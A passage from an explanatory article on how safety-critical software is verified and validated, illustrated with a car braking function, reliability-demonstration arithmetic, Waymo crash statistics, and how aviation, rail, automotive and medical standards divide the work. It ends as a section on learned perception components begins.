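AI provers can help find some of these mistakes. In the Vero study, agents could submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference program violated it, and these proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. Such proofs would not expose the weak braking postcondition, because it is easy to satisfy and a correct program also meets it.

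Ma and colleagues checked for weak specifications by requiring each one to reject the original faulty program and most variants made by changing one small part of the correct program. Engineers could apply this check to the braking function by substituting a version that always returns false. If the verifier accepts that version, the postcondition is too weak.

They could also change 16,000 to 8,000. The two-part postcondition would correctly reject this version, even though it is the one that would stop the car in the rain.

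## How software is checked against its intended use

Engineers validate software by comparing it with something other than its requirement, because the requirement may itself be wrong. Without such a comparison, they could not discover that the rejected version of the braking program is the safer one in the rain.

The table lists the usual substitutes and the people who judge the result.

| Stage | Activity | Source of truth | Who judges |
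|---|---|---|---|
| Before code | Hazard analysis | The ways people could get hurt | Safety engineers, with people who know brakes and roads |
| Before code | Requirements review | What users and other affected people need | Those people, or somebody who speaks for them |
| Before code | Prototype or executable model | How users react to it, and what it does in realistic conditions | Users and engineers |
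| After integration | Scenario tests | A safe outcome in a realistic situation | Test engineers and safety specialists |
| After integration | Simulation with real hardware | A simulated car and road | Engineers, once somebody has validated the simulator |
| After integration | User trials | What ordinary users do and understand | Users, and the people observing them |
| After integration | Field trials | Real roads, traffic and weather | The developers, the customer or an independent assessor |
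| In service | Monitoring and incident reports | Crashes, injuries and near misses | The maker and the regulator |

### Before anyone writes code

Hazard analysis starts with the ways people could get hurt and works back to the causes. For the braking system, engineers might consider what happens if the brake command never comes, comes when the road is clear, comes too late or ends too soon. They then look for what could cause each of these failures. Rain or a hill could make a command at 29 metres too late. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity cancels about 1 m/s² of the braking, which leaves 7 m/s² even in the dry. The car then needs about 33 metres to stop, and it hits the obstacle at 7 m/s (25 km/h). The engineers had assumed a level road without writing it down, so testing against the requirement would not have revealed the problem.

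In a requirements review, people check whether the draft describes what they need. NASA's handbook suggests including the customer, the developers, the author of the requirements, a representative of the connected systems, and specialists in subjects such as safety. Reviewers can also compare viewpoints to find conflicts. For example, a pedestrian would want a car with automatic braking to brake early, while the driver behind would want it not to brake unnecessarily. NASA's sample list doesn't include anyone like the pedestrian, so a safety specialist may have to argue for people who are affected by the car but didn't buy it.

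Showing the reviewers the planned tests also helps. A driver may have no opinion about "a = 8 m/s²" but could easily notice that all 400 test descriptions begin with "dry road".

NASA's handbook cites the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter as one that requirements validation could have prevented. An interface document specified metric units for a file used to calculate the spacecraft's trajectory, but the ground software supplied English units. According to the handbook, the software's requirements specified English units, so it would have passed a test against those requirements alone.

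Prototypes let people react to behaviour instead of text. The braking team could fit rough software to a test car, or write an executable model, a small program that simulates a car braking as the requirement specifies. If a customer sets the road to "wet" and the model uses a realistic deceleration, the simulated car hits the obstacle and the team sees the problem early. NASA warns that people looking at a prototype may discuss its appearance and forget what the product has to do. Teams also often fail to revalidate requirements after changing them.

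### After the parts come together

A scenario test describes a situation and a safe outcome. For example, a car might approach a stationary lorry beyond a bend on a wet road while its driver is looking at a phone. The car passes if it avoids the lorry, regardless of whether it sent the brake command at 29 metres, although that detail is useful for diagnosing a failure.

Some scenarios are too dangerous or rare to stage on a track. In hardware-in-the-loop simulation, engineers connect the car's real brake computer to another computer that imitates the sensors and calculates the car's motion. They can then repeat a near-collision thousands of times without risking anyone. The real hardware may expose timing faults that a software-only simulation would miss. But if the simulator's programmers also assumed braking at 8 m/s² on every road, the simulated car will stop in time in every run.

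Trials with representative users test how people respond to the system, which engineers can't simulate well. A company's own test drivers know when the car is about to brake automatically and why, but ordinary drivers may mistake the warning for a fault, press the accelerator in surprise or switch the system off after two false alarms. Observers should therefore record what drivers do as well as what they say they like.

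In a field trial, a self-driving car is exposed to traffic and weather that nobody arranged. Developers have usually put a trained operator behind the wheel, ready to take over. This protects the public but makes the results harder to interpret, because after each intervention somebody has to work out whether the car would have crashed without it. They generally do this by modeling what would have happened next, so the answer depends on the model's accuracy.

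### Validating the simulator

A simulator used to produce evidence also needs to be validated, but the 1968 definition gives little guidance on how to do this. *Validation and Verification of Simulation Models* (Sargent, 2004) divides the work into more specific checks. The table shows these checks for a simulator of braking on wet roads.

| Check | What it covers | For the wet-road simulator |
|---|---|---|
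| Data validity | The data are adequate and correct | Did anyone measure grip with worn tyres as well as new ones? |
| Conceptual model validity | The theories and assumptions are correct, and the model is reasonable for its purpose | Is one constant deceleration good enough, or does grip change too much with speed? |
| Computerized model verification | The program implements the conceptual model correctly | Does it give 54 metres for a deceleration of 4 m/s²? |
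| Operational validity | The output is accurate enough for the purpose, over the intended range of conditions | Do real cars stop where the simulated ones do? |

The last check needs a definition of "accurate enough", and Sargent recommends agreeing on one before building the model or very soon afterwards. Suppose the braking team decides that simulated stopping distances must be within 2 metres of real ones. Real cars stop in 29.5 metres on average in the dry and 57 in the wet, while the simulator gives 29 and 54. The simulator is valid for dry roads but not wet ones, even though its program contains no mistakes. It would still be accurate enough for a cruder purpose, such as showing that 29 metres is far too short a stopping distance in the rain.

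Sensitivity analysis shows the team which simulation inputs most need to be accurate. Reducing the simulated deceleration on a wet road by 5% adds 2.6 metres to the stopping distance at 20 m/s, while increasing the delay by 5% adds only 0.2 metres, so the team should spend its money on measuring grip.

A handful of real stops may be too few for the comparison. Sargent distinguishes the risk of rejecting a valid model (the builder's risk) from the risk of accepting an invalid one (the user's risk). With few observations, an inaccurate model has a good chance of being accepted. He considers it extremely important to keep the user's risk small, which makes sense for a simulator that will later be used as evidence that a car is safe.

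Sargent also considers who should decide whether a model is valid. The developers often do, but he thinks it is better to involve users heavily when the development team is small, and an independent party when the project is large. He advises against adding up scores for different aspects of a model, because it could get a passing total and still have a defect that needs correcting. He also thinks high confidence in a model is usually impossible without data on the real system. Simulation can therefore reduce the number of braking tests that engineers run with real cars on wet roads, but it can't replace all of them.

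### How much failure-free experience is enough?

If a system has run for a long time without failing under the conditions of its intended use, how low a failure rate does this support?

If the system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). Engineers who want 95% confidence that the rate is at most λ can choose T so that a system with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through:

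e^(−λT) = 0.05

T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

A worse system would have an even smaller chance of passing. The 95% describes how strict the test is, and doesn't mean that this system has a 95% probability of being good enough. That probability also depends on how likely the system was to be good enough before the test.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free experience needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours (10⁻⁴ per hour) | 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years |
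| 1 in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour) | 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years |
| 1 in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |

If the system fails once during testing, the 3 in the formula rises to 4.7, and if it fails twice, to 6.3. For equipment that acts only when something else goes wrong, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, engineers can count demands instead of hours. Showing that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands takes 3,000 demands without a failure.

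In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour using the example of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years. At that rate, a given critical system has roughly a one in ten chance of failing on at least one of the aircraft. Each aircraft has many such systems, so a target this strict is reasonable even though nobody can test for it directly.

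Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but they noted that the cost of these systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

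Butler and Finelli also examined a popular way around the problem. Engineers fix each fault as testing reveals it, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line to predict when the program will be reliable enough. In one experimental program, the probability of failure on each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over a handful of fixes. Butler and Finelli extended the line and calculated that the program would reach their target after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years, because by then the program would hardly ever fail. For the six programs in the experiment, finding the last fault that had to be fixed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

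Littlewood and Strigini explain that finding and fixing faults improves software reliability more slowly over time, because faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so removing each one helps less. When testers of a command and control system had seen 40 failures, they had run it for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure. By the 130th failure, this ratio had risen to 70.

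Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if a system runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, someone with no prior opinion of it should see an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without one. To see an even chance of a million failure-free hours after the same test, a person would have to be practically convinced beforehand that the system could run that long. That confidence could come from a simple design or a good record with similar systems, but Littlewood and Strigini found that such evidence was usually too weak to fill a gap of several orders of magnitude.

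Computers have since become much faster. A thousand machines, each simulating a system at a thousand times its normal speed, could simulate 3 billion hours of operation in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very extensive testing feasible, but point out that other doubts then matter more, namely whether the equipment that feeds in the simulated inputs and the program that decides whether each output was correct can be trusted.

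They also reject a single numerical limit for all software, because some systems are much simpler or easier to test than others. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can meaningfully quantify software reliability in at least one real case, though probably not in every case. He worries that a team that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk when it could have quantified reliability.

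### 275 million miles

The formula also works with miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

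This is the easiest case, because it assumes nobody dies. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference with 95% confidence, which would take their 100 cars about 500 years. They concluded that developers couldn't prove the cars safe by test driving before selling them, and that pilot schemes might be an essential step between testing and sale.

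Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has since covered almost exactly that distance. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Most of the evidence came from carrying passengers, so it arrived after the cars were allowed to carry them.

The two mileages are nearly equal, but that doesn't settle the question about deaths. If nobody had died in a crash involving one of the cars, the formula would put the upper limit at 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure for people. But Waymo's published comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries. It shows 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. If one of the three had killed one person, the upper limit would be 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, and if each had,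 it would be 2.9. The human death rate is also a poor match, since it covers all American roads and vehicles, including motorcycles.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large.

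Injuries are also common enough to show a difference early. Over 2 million miles, drivers with the human rate would have about 7.5 injury crashes, and cars with Waymo's rate would have 1.3. A fleet with the human rate would have only a 2% chance of two or fewer crashes, so seeing just two would already be good evidence that a fleet was safer. Deaths are about 350 times rarer than these injury crashes, so showing the same relative improvement in deaths with the same confidence would take roughly 700 million miles.

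A large sample doesn't correct a biased comparison. People fail to report many crashes to the police, so Waymo raised the human injury crash rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo also adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception, but Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, so the result evidently depends on which crashes are counted and which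 benchmark is used.

### When the software changes

The 3/λ calculation assumes that the system stays the same throughout. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles without a death, receives an update, and then drives another 75 million without a death. The new version has driven only 75 million miles, which support an upper limit of 4 deaths per 100 million miles. If the system had not changed, all 275 million miles would count and the limit would be 1.09.

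Littlewood and Strigini give a reason to ignore the first 200 million, even if the update fixed a known fault. A bad fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. They saw no way to become highly confident in a fix except to run the software for a long time and see no failure arise from it.

Engineers can still use the miles driven before a software update if they can argue that the update left most of the system's behaviour unchanged. They might show that the altered code runs only in car parks, or replay old journeys through both versions and study every difference. The argument is easier to make when the update is small. It becomes part of the evidence, and somebody has to check it.

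A fleet that drives hundreds of millions of miles over several years will probably have used many software versions, so its crash rate is an average over all of them. If a new version doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes during the last 5 million miles, there would be about seven injury crashes in those miles instead of three or four, which would hardly show in a total of 180. A company can release an update to a few cars first and look at their results separately, but it then has few miles to judge by.

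### Monitoring in service

Once the system is in use, its makers can check it against what happens to people, which the requirements were meant to influence. Waymo calls its crash comparison "retrospective validation" and says it uses other methods to assess whether its cars are ready for the road. It counts its own crashes using the reports that American regulators require from operators of self-driving cars, so other researchers can check the count.

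Crash statistics cover only the roads where the cars have driven and the events that somebody counts. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed out that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways. In November 2026, California's regulators called the cars an "imminent hazard" and took them off freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

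The company said that nobody had crashed or been hurt. Both sides could be right, because a car that drives into a closed lane and hits nobody doesn't raise the crash rate, but the next closed lane may have workers in it. Regulators who waited for the injury figures to get worse would be leaving those workers at risk in order to collect data.

An incident report is most useful when engineers use it to revise their earlier work. They can add the construction zone to their hazard analysis, write a requirement for it and turn it into a scenario that every later version has to pass. They should also check whether drivers have come to rely on the system, because an old user trial would then be a poor guide to how they drive now. Sargent recommends scheduling regular reviews of any simulation model that people will use for a long time, and the same advice suits the product.

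### The objection that validation never ends

Some engineers distrust validation because it has no natural stopping point. A team can finish testing a list of 400 requirements, but there are always more roads, drivers and weather conditions to consider. The judgements are also subjective. One reviewer may accept a needless stop every 10,000 miles while another finds it intolerable, so a company facing a launch date can keep asking reviewers until one is satisfied.

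The best protection is to agree on acceptance criteria before anyone sees the results. Sargent recommends that a model's developers and sponsors, and its users if possible, settle the validation approach, a minimum set of techniques and the required accuracy in advance. For the braking system, the developers, the customer and an independent assessor might agree on the following before the trial:

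- The car will make 100 runs at a dummy obstacle on wet roads, at speeds and with tyres that the assessor chooses.
- It must stop in time in every run.
- It must not brake needlessly more than once in 50,000 miles of ordinary driving.
- If the software changes during the trial, the count starts again.

The people involved still need judgement to choose these numbers, but they can't adjust them to suit a disappointing result. They can also work out in advance what they could conclude from a pass. By the same formula, 100 successes in 100 runs support a failure probability of at most about 3%. If the customer needs 1 in 1,000, everyone will know before the trial that it needs about 2,900 more runs.

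Fixed criteria make part of validation very similar to verification, because the team again compares the product with a written list. The list could be wrong in the same way as the original requirement. But it describes what happens on the road rather than what the software sends to the brakes, and people other than the programmers helped write it.

Even with criteria, people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect think estimating failure probabilities for design faults wastes effort and invites self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini disagree, because a calculation that reveals how little anyone knows before a system enters service is useful to the people deciding whether to use it. If the evidence can't support the original target, a customer or regulator could accept a weaker one for the first years of operation.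 Littlewood and Strigini regard this as a social and political decision, and would rather people made it openly than stretched the technical evidence to avoid it.

The criteria should set a minimum for the trial without limiting what people may learn from it. If the car stops in time but brakes so violently that a child seat comes loose, the team should stop the trial and find out why, even though the run meets the criteria.

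## How aviation, rail, car and medical standards divide the two

Verification means roughly the same thing in the aviation, rail, car and medical device industries, but the meaning of validation varies. An aircraft maker should validate the requirements before the software team receives them. A railway supplier has to appoint somebody to validate the software. A carmaker validates the complete vehicle. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses "software validation" so broadly that it includes most of verification.

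The table summarises these arrangements, along with IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry.

| Standard | What people verify | What people validate | Who does it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and ARP4754B (aircraft) | The software, against requirements passed down from the system | The requirements, at aircraft and system level | The aircraft maker and its suppliers | Test cases, results and trace data for the software, and validation records for the system |
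| IEC 61508 (industry) | The output of each phase, against its inputs | The software and the whole system, each against its own safety requirements | The developers, with an independent assessment | Verification and validation records |
| EN 50716 (rail) | The output of each phase, against requirements and plans | The software, against its requirements and intended application | A verifier and a validator | Verification reports and a validation report |
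| ISO 26262 (cars) | Each product, including software, against its requirements | The vehicle, against its safety goals | Usually the supplier for its own part, and the carmaker for the vehicle | Verification reports and a safety validation report |
| IEC 62304 and FDA rules (medical) | The software, against its requirements | The device and its software, against user needs and intended use | The device maker | Design, test and validation records |

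### Aviation: validate the requirements, verify the software

DO-178C is the guidance that aviation regulators accept for software on aircraft. A separate safety process first assigns the software a level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The developers must then meet a list of objectives for that level. Most of these concern verification, and none requires the developers to validate the software.

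In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-178C. For Level D software, the developers first show that their software requirements correctly refine the requirements they received from the system's engineers, and then that the finished code satisfies the software requirements. DO-178C treats this as enough to conclude that the software does its job at an acceptable level of safety.

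This conclusion is about safety, although both steps concern only correctness. Holloway and Graydon point out that equating safety with correctness is not justified in general. Doing so here assumes that someone else has already ensured that the system's requirements are valid and sufficient for safety. If they are not, following DO-178C may just produce software that correctly implements bad requirements.

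On the A320, for example, software testers would confirm that the spoilers respond to the load and wheel-speed signals as specified. The engineers responsible for the braking system and the aircraft, not the testers, would have to ask whether those signals are reliable on a flooded runway.

Those engineers work to a different document, SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), which covers the validation of requirements and the verification of the design, and refers readers to DO-178C for software. EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024), a memorandum from the European regulator, applies the same guidelines from the whole aircraft down to individual equipment, but not to the software inside it. Engineers also have to consider external events when they analyse failures, and the memorandum's definitions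 give runway conditions as an example, which would include a wet runway.

Software on its own has no intended use to validate it against, so it isn't validated separately. The FAA's approvals follow the same logic. Holloway and Graydon note that the agency has long approved software only as part of a specific product.

#### Details the programmers add

Suppose the programmers make the spoiler program wait until the load has lasted 0.2 seconds, so that a flickering sensor can't trigger it. This wait is a derived requirement, and it could delay the spoilers on a bouncing landing. DO-178C therefore requires the developers to report derived requirements to the people assessing the system's safety.

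The terms change if the same delay is in a circuit. *Validation*, a chapter in a book on airborne electronic hardware, explains that validation in hardware design means showing that derived requirements are correct and complete. So a circuit designer would "validate" the 0.2 seconds, while a programmer would report it to the safety engineers, and in either case someone would question the number.

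DO-178C requires independence for only some objectives, and the number depends on the software's level. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* explains independence as verification by people who did not develop the item they are checking.

#### When nobody validates the requirements

Each side may wrongly think the other has validated the requirements. In *Safety Issues and Shortcomings With Requirements Definition, Validation, and Verification Processes*, a Boeing study for the FAA, DeSalvo and Fogarty (2016) investigated problems of this kind by examining eight real cases, reviewing the industry's guidelines and questioning ten Boeing specialists. One of the four main causes they identified was incomplete, incorrect or missing requirements. They recommended clearer roles for aircraft makers and suppliers, particularly in validation, so that a complete and correct set of requirements exists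 before software work begins.

The study can't show how often such mistakes happen, because the researchers chose the cases and most of the opinions came from one company. But it explains why the division has become harder to maintain. On the Boeing 377 of 1949, the systems were physically separate and one designer could define the connections between them. On a modern airliner, many functions share computers and power supplies. DeSalvo and Fogarty describe a hypothetical aircraft that brakes poorly because of how the shared computers handle deceleration data after a failure. Each system's requirements could look right even though the combination is dangerous.

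Holloway and Graydon question whether engineers can still keep safety assessment and software development in separate processes as software performs more functions.

Regulators even use different editions of the system guidelines. EASA's memorandum uses the 2023 edition, while the FAA's still-active advisory circular, *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), recognises the previous one. Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* reports that the FAA has not revised the circular to cite the new edition, although the FAA's 2026 lists of aircraft issues mention that edition.

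### Industry and rail: a person with the power to refuse

IEC 61508 applies to safety systems in places such as chemical plants, and several industries have based their own standards on it. Its 2010 edition defines software validation as confirming that the software satisfies its safety requirements. By this definition, braking software that assumes 8 m/s² could be valid, as it was under the 1983 IEEE definition. Engineers also validate the whole system against written safety requirements, so they would have to notice the problem with rain earlier, while analysing the hazards from which they derive those requirements.

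Validas' *What Is EN 50716?* describes the railway standard as applying IEC 61508's principles. EN 50716 covers software for signalling and for trains. It replaced EN 50128 and EN 50657, and European countries had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting national standards.

CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the text of EN 50716, defines verification and validation almost exactly as ISO 9000 does. The work it describes is more demanding than in IEC 61508. The validator must show both that the software fulfils its requirements and that it is "fit for its intended application".

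The standard gives these duties to particular people, whose names the supplier must record:

| Role | Main question | Result | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Does the output of each phase fulfil the requirements and plans? | Verification plan and reports | Can't manage the requirements, design the software or write the code |
| Validator | Does the software fulfil its requirements and suit its application? | Validation plan and report, and a decision on release | The same, and can't be the project manager |
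| Assessor | Is the software fit for purpose, and did the others do their work properly? | Assessment plan and report | Must be outside the project team and organisationally independent of it |

The required independence depends on the risk. EN 50716 has five integrity levels, Basic Integrity and levels 1 to 4. It requires an assessor from level 1 upwards. At levels 3 and 4, the validator must not report to the project manager, who might prioritize the delivery date.

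Suppose a train's software assumes that the train can always slow at 0.8 m/s². At 40 m/s (144 km/h), the train would need 1,000 metres to stop, ignoring any delay. If wet leaves on the rails halve the deceleration, the stopping distance doubles. A verifier can confirm that the software brakes 1,000 metres before a red signal, as required. The validator has to understand how the software will behave on a real railway and review the requirements against those conditions, so accounting for wet leaves is the validator's responsibility. The validator can demand more tests, recommend limits on where the software may run or refuse to release it.

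A validator could still miss the leaves, because only about three of the 15 responsibilities the standard gives the role directly concern the software's use. Many of the others are checks that the verification, tests and documents are complete. A busy validator could easily spend most of the project on those checks and accept the 0.8 m/s² without much thought.

The CENELEC standard also separates verifiers and validators from developers much more firmly than from each other. It lets one person hold several roles unless a rule forbids it, and no rule forbids a validator from doing the verifier's work. At levels 3 and 4, a second validator must then review that work. The firmer separation from developers fits the standard's stated aims of stopping people in different roles from sharing the same misconceptions and protecting their judgements from commercial pressure.

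CENELEC doesn't explain why railways validate software separately and aviation doesn't. One likely reason is that railway suppliers often write a generic program and adapt it to each site by changing its data. The same program might prevent conflicting train movements at hundreds of stations, each with its own track layout. It makes sense to validate the program once for that kind of use, then validate the data for each station. The standard has a separate chapter on such data, and notes that different intended uses can call for several validations.

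### Cars: validate the vehicle

Under ISO 26262, engineers first work out how a malfunction in a car's electronics could hurt people and write safety goals, such as "the car must not brake hard when the road is clear". They derive more detailed requirements from these goals, down to those for the software, and verify each product against its requirements. The standard reserves the term "safety validation" for checks on the complete vehicle, which are meant to confirm that the safety goals are adequate and that the vehicle achieves them.

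A supplier can't do this alone, because the same software can be safe in one vehicle and dangerous in another. Suppose a set of brakes can produce a force of 12,000 newtons. It slows a 1,500 kg car at 8 m/s², and the car stops in the usual 29 metres from 20 m/s. In a loaded van weighing 2,400 kg, the same force gives only 5 m/s², so the van needs 44 metres. If the software still starts braking 29 metres from an obstacle, the van hits it at about 12 m/s (44 km/h). The supplier's tests would have the same results for both vehicles.

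Suppliers often develop a part before they know which vehicle it will go into. ISO 26262 allows this if they state their assumptions about the vehicle, and calls the part a "safety element out of context". The braking supplier might write "the vehicle can decelerate at 8 m/s²", and the carmaker would then have to check whether its van can. In Jackson's terms, the supplier hands over part of W together with the program. This works well as long as the supplier recognises its own assumptions and the carmaker reads them.

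ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. If a car brakes as its designers intended, but too late for a wet road, the hazard falls mainly under a companion standard, ISO 21448.

### Medical devices: one broad term

The international standard for medical device software, IEC 62304, is closer to the aviation model. It covers the development, verification and maintenance of the software but expressly excludes the validation and final release of the device, even if the device is entirely software, such as a program that calculates a dose.

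In the FDA's 2002 guidance, *General Principles of Software Validation*, validation means confirming that the software's specifications conform to user needs and intended uses, and that the software can consistently fulfil its requirements. The second part includes much of what other industries call verification. The FDA treats testing, inspections and analyses throughout development all as evidence that the software is validated.

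The FDA may use the broad meaning partly for historical reasons. Its *Glossary of Computer System Software Development Terminology* (1995), which the agency compiled for its inspectors and other staff, took many of its definitions from older standards, including FIPS 101, which has two definitions of validation. The FDA also has a practical reason to use the broad meaning. It holds one manufacturer responsible for the finished device, so it has less need to divide the work between a system's engineers and a software supplier.

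In September 2025 the FDA issued final guidance on "computer software assurance", which lets manufacturers match their checks to the risk. It covers software that companies use in production and in their quality systems, not software inside the device. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices. Design verification and design validation remain separate requirements under this standard.

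### One wrong alarm threshold

An infusion pump pushes medicine through a tube into a patient. If something blocks the tube, the patient stops getting medicine, but the pump sounds an alarm only once the pressure has risen to a threshold.

The delay depends on how far the tube stretches. If it holds an extra c millilitres for each unit of pressure, the threshold is p and the pump delivers q millilitres per hour, then the time in hours until the alarm is

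t = cp/q

Suppose a hypothetical pump sounds an alarm when the pressure in its tube reaches 600 mmHg, and the tube holds an extra 0.001 mL per mmHg. When the line is blocked, the pump has to push in 0.6 mL before the alarm sounds. This takes 36 seconds for an adult receiving 60 mL per hour, but 36 minutes for a newborn receiving 1 mL per hour. If a nurse then clears the blockage carelessly, the 0.6 mL could reach the baby all at once.

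A threshold of 150 mmHg would reduce the baby's wait to 9 minutes. It would also cause more false alarms, for example when an adult bends an arm, so the lowest threshold doesn't suit every patient.

Suppose 150 mmHg is the right setting for newborns, but a pump for newborns goes on sale set to 600 mmHg. The table shows which activity should have caught the mistake, depending on where it arose.

| How the 600 got there | Under the medical rules | Under an aviation-style division |
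|---|---|---|
| The software requirement says 150, but a programmer typed 600 | Software verification, which the FDA counts towards software validation | Software verification |
| The pump's requirement says 150, but somebody copied it into the software requirement as 600 | Verification of the software requirements | Software verification, which includes comparing the software requirements with the system's |
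| The pump's requirement says only "sound an alarm if the tube is blocked", and the programmers chose 600 | Risk analysis, or validation of the pump and its software | The system's safety assessment, after the programmers report a derived requirement |
| The pump's requirement says 600 | Validation of the pump and its software | Validation of the pump's requirements, before the software team receives them |

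The two systems treat a programmer's typing error in much the same way, apart from the name. The important difference is in the last row. Under the FDA's definition, a company that tested its software only against the figure of 600 has not finished validating it. Under the aviation-style division, the software team has done its job, and whoever approved the pump's requirements is responsible for the mistake.

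Neither approach is certain to catch the problem. Medical device makers validate a representative product in real or simulated use, but if they block the tube only while the pump runs at 60 mL per hour, the alarm sounds after 36 seconds and the delay seems acceptable. An aviation-style review happens earlier, when the alarm threshold is easy to change, but a reviewer reading "600 mmHg" has to consider a baby receiving 1 mL per hour, for whom the alarm would take much longer to sound.

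An aviation-style division would also be a poor fit for many pump makers. In a small company, the same few engineers may write both the pump's requirements and its software, with no separate team to validate what they wrote. Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would not serve communities where software developers usually create their own requirements. A pump maker that followed only IEC 62304 would have the same problem, because it could follow the whole standard correctly and still sell a pump with the wrong threshold.

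If the pump's software and requirements both have the value 150, but a factory computer loads 600 into each pump, the fault is in production. The FDA's 2025 guidance would then apply to the factory's software.

### Selling to more than one industry

A supplier can probably reuse much of its technical work, since a test of the braking formula gives the same answer in a train and a car, but the paperwork is harder to reuse. EN 50716 automatically accepts software developed under the older railway standards. A program developed only to DO-178C counts as "pre-existing software", as commercial and open-source products do, and has to meet extra requirements.

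Moving software into aviation can also be expensive. George Romanski explained in CrossTalk (2001), an American defence software journal, that an operating system used on an aircraft needs evidence at least as strong as that required for the programs running on it. If the developer of an existing operating system can't supply that evidence, the aircraft project has to reconstruct the requirements, design information, tests and reviews. At the higher software levels, years of trouble-free use can't replace this work, because they can't show that the code contains no unintended functions.

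A component supplier also couldn't apply to the FAA directly for approval of its product, so an aircraft or subsystem maker had to submit the evidence as part of its own project. Under a draft policy, the FAA could then give the supplier a letter to support reuse elsewhere. Romanski was writing about DO-178B, the previous edition, but the basic difficulty remains for any supplier whose customers approve whole products.

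The standards also differ over validation. If the supplier reports only that its software is "validated", a railway customer may expect a validator's judgement about a particular application, while an aircraft maker may not know what to do with the claim. The supplier would do better to state which requirements the software met, which intended use was considered and which assumptions the customer still has to check. For the braking software, those assumptions would include the mass of the vehicle and the grip of the road.

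## Why the line blurs for learned components

Suppose the braking supplier replaces its obstacle sensor with a camera and a pedestrian detector trained on labelled photographs. The detector is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations. Programmers write the chain, but during training a computer adjusts the numbers in it, called weights, until the network classifies most of the photographs correctly. The trained detector gives each image a score, and the software treats any score above zero as a pedestrian.

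Engineers can still verify the code that calculates the car's stopping distance, which is 29 metres from 20 m/s in the dry. They can't verify the learned detector in the same way, because nobody knows how to write a specification for it.

### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

The rule "Brake when the gap is at most 29 metres" compares two numbers, but a specification for the detector would have to define which patterns of brightness, across perhaps a million pixels, show a pedestrian.

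The word "pedestrian" is hard to define even in English. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", and suggests that "person" may be closer to what the engineers meant. For example, the car should also stop for somebody in a wheelchair, who isn't going on foot. But "person" is too broad, since it includes the driver of the car in front.

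*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests that functions of this kind may be "inherently unspecifiable", but it recommends partial requirements where engineers can find them. For example, if pedestrians are always less than nine feet (2.7 metres) tall, the software can reject anything taller. This would prevent some false alarms, but not those caused by shorter objects such as dustbins.

The difficulty comes from perception more than from learning. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) points out that learned controllers, which decide how a machine should move, usually have precise mathematical requirements. In June 2026, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* still listed how to specify perception among the problems that need new languages.

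Without a specification, most of the usual ways of verifying code lose some or all of their force:

| Method | For the stopping-distance function | For the detector |
|---|---|---|
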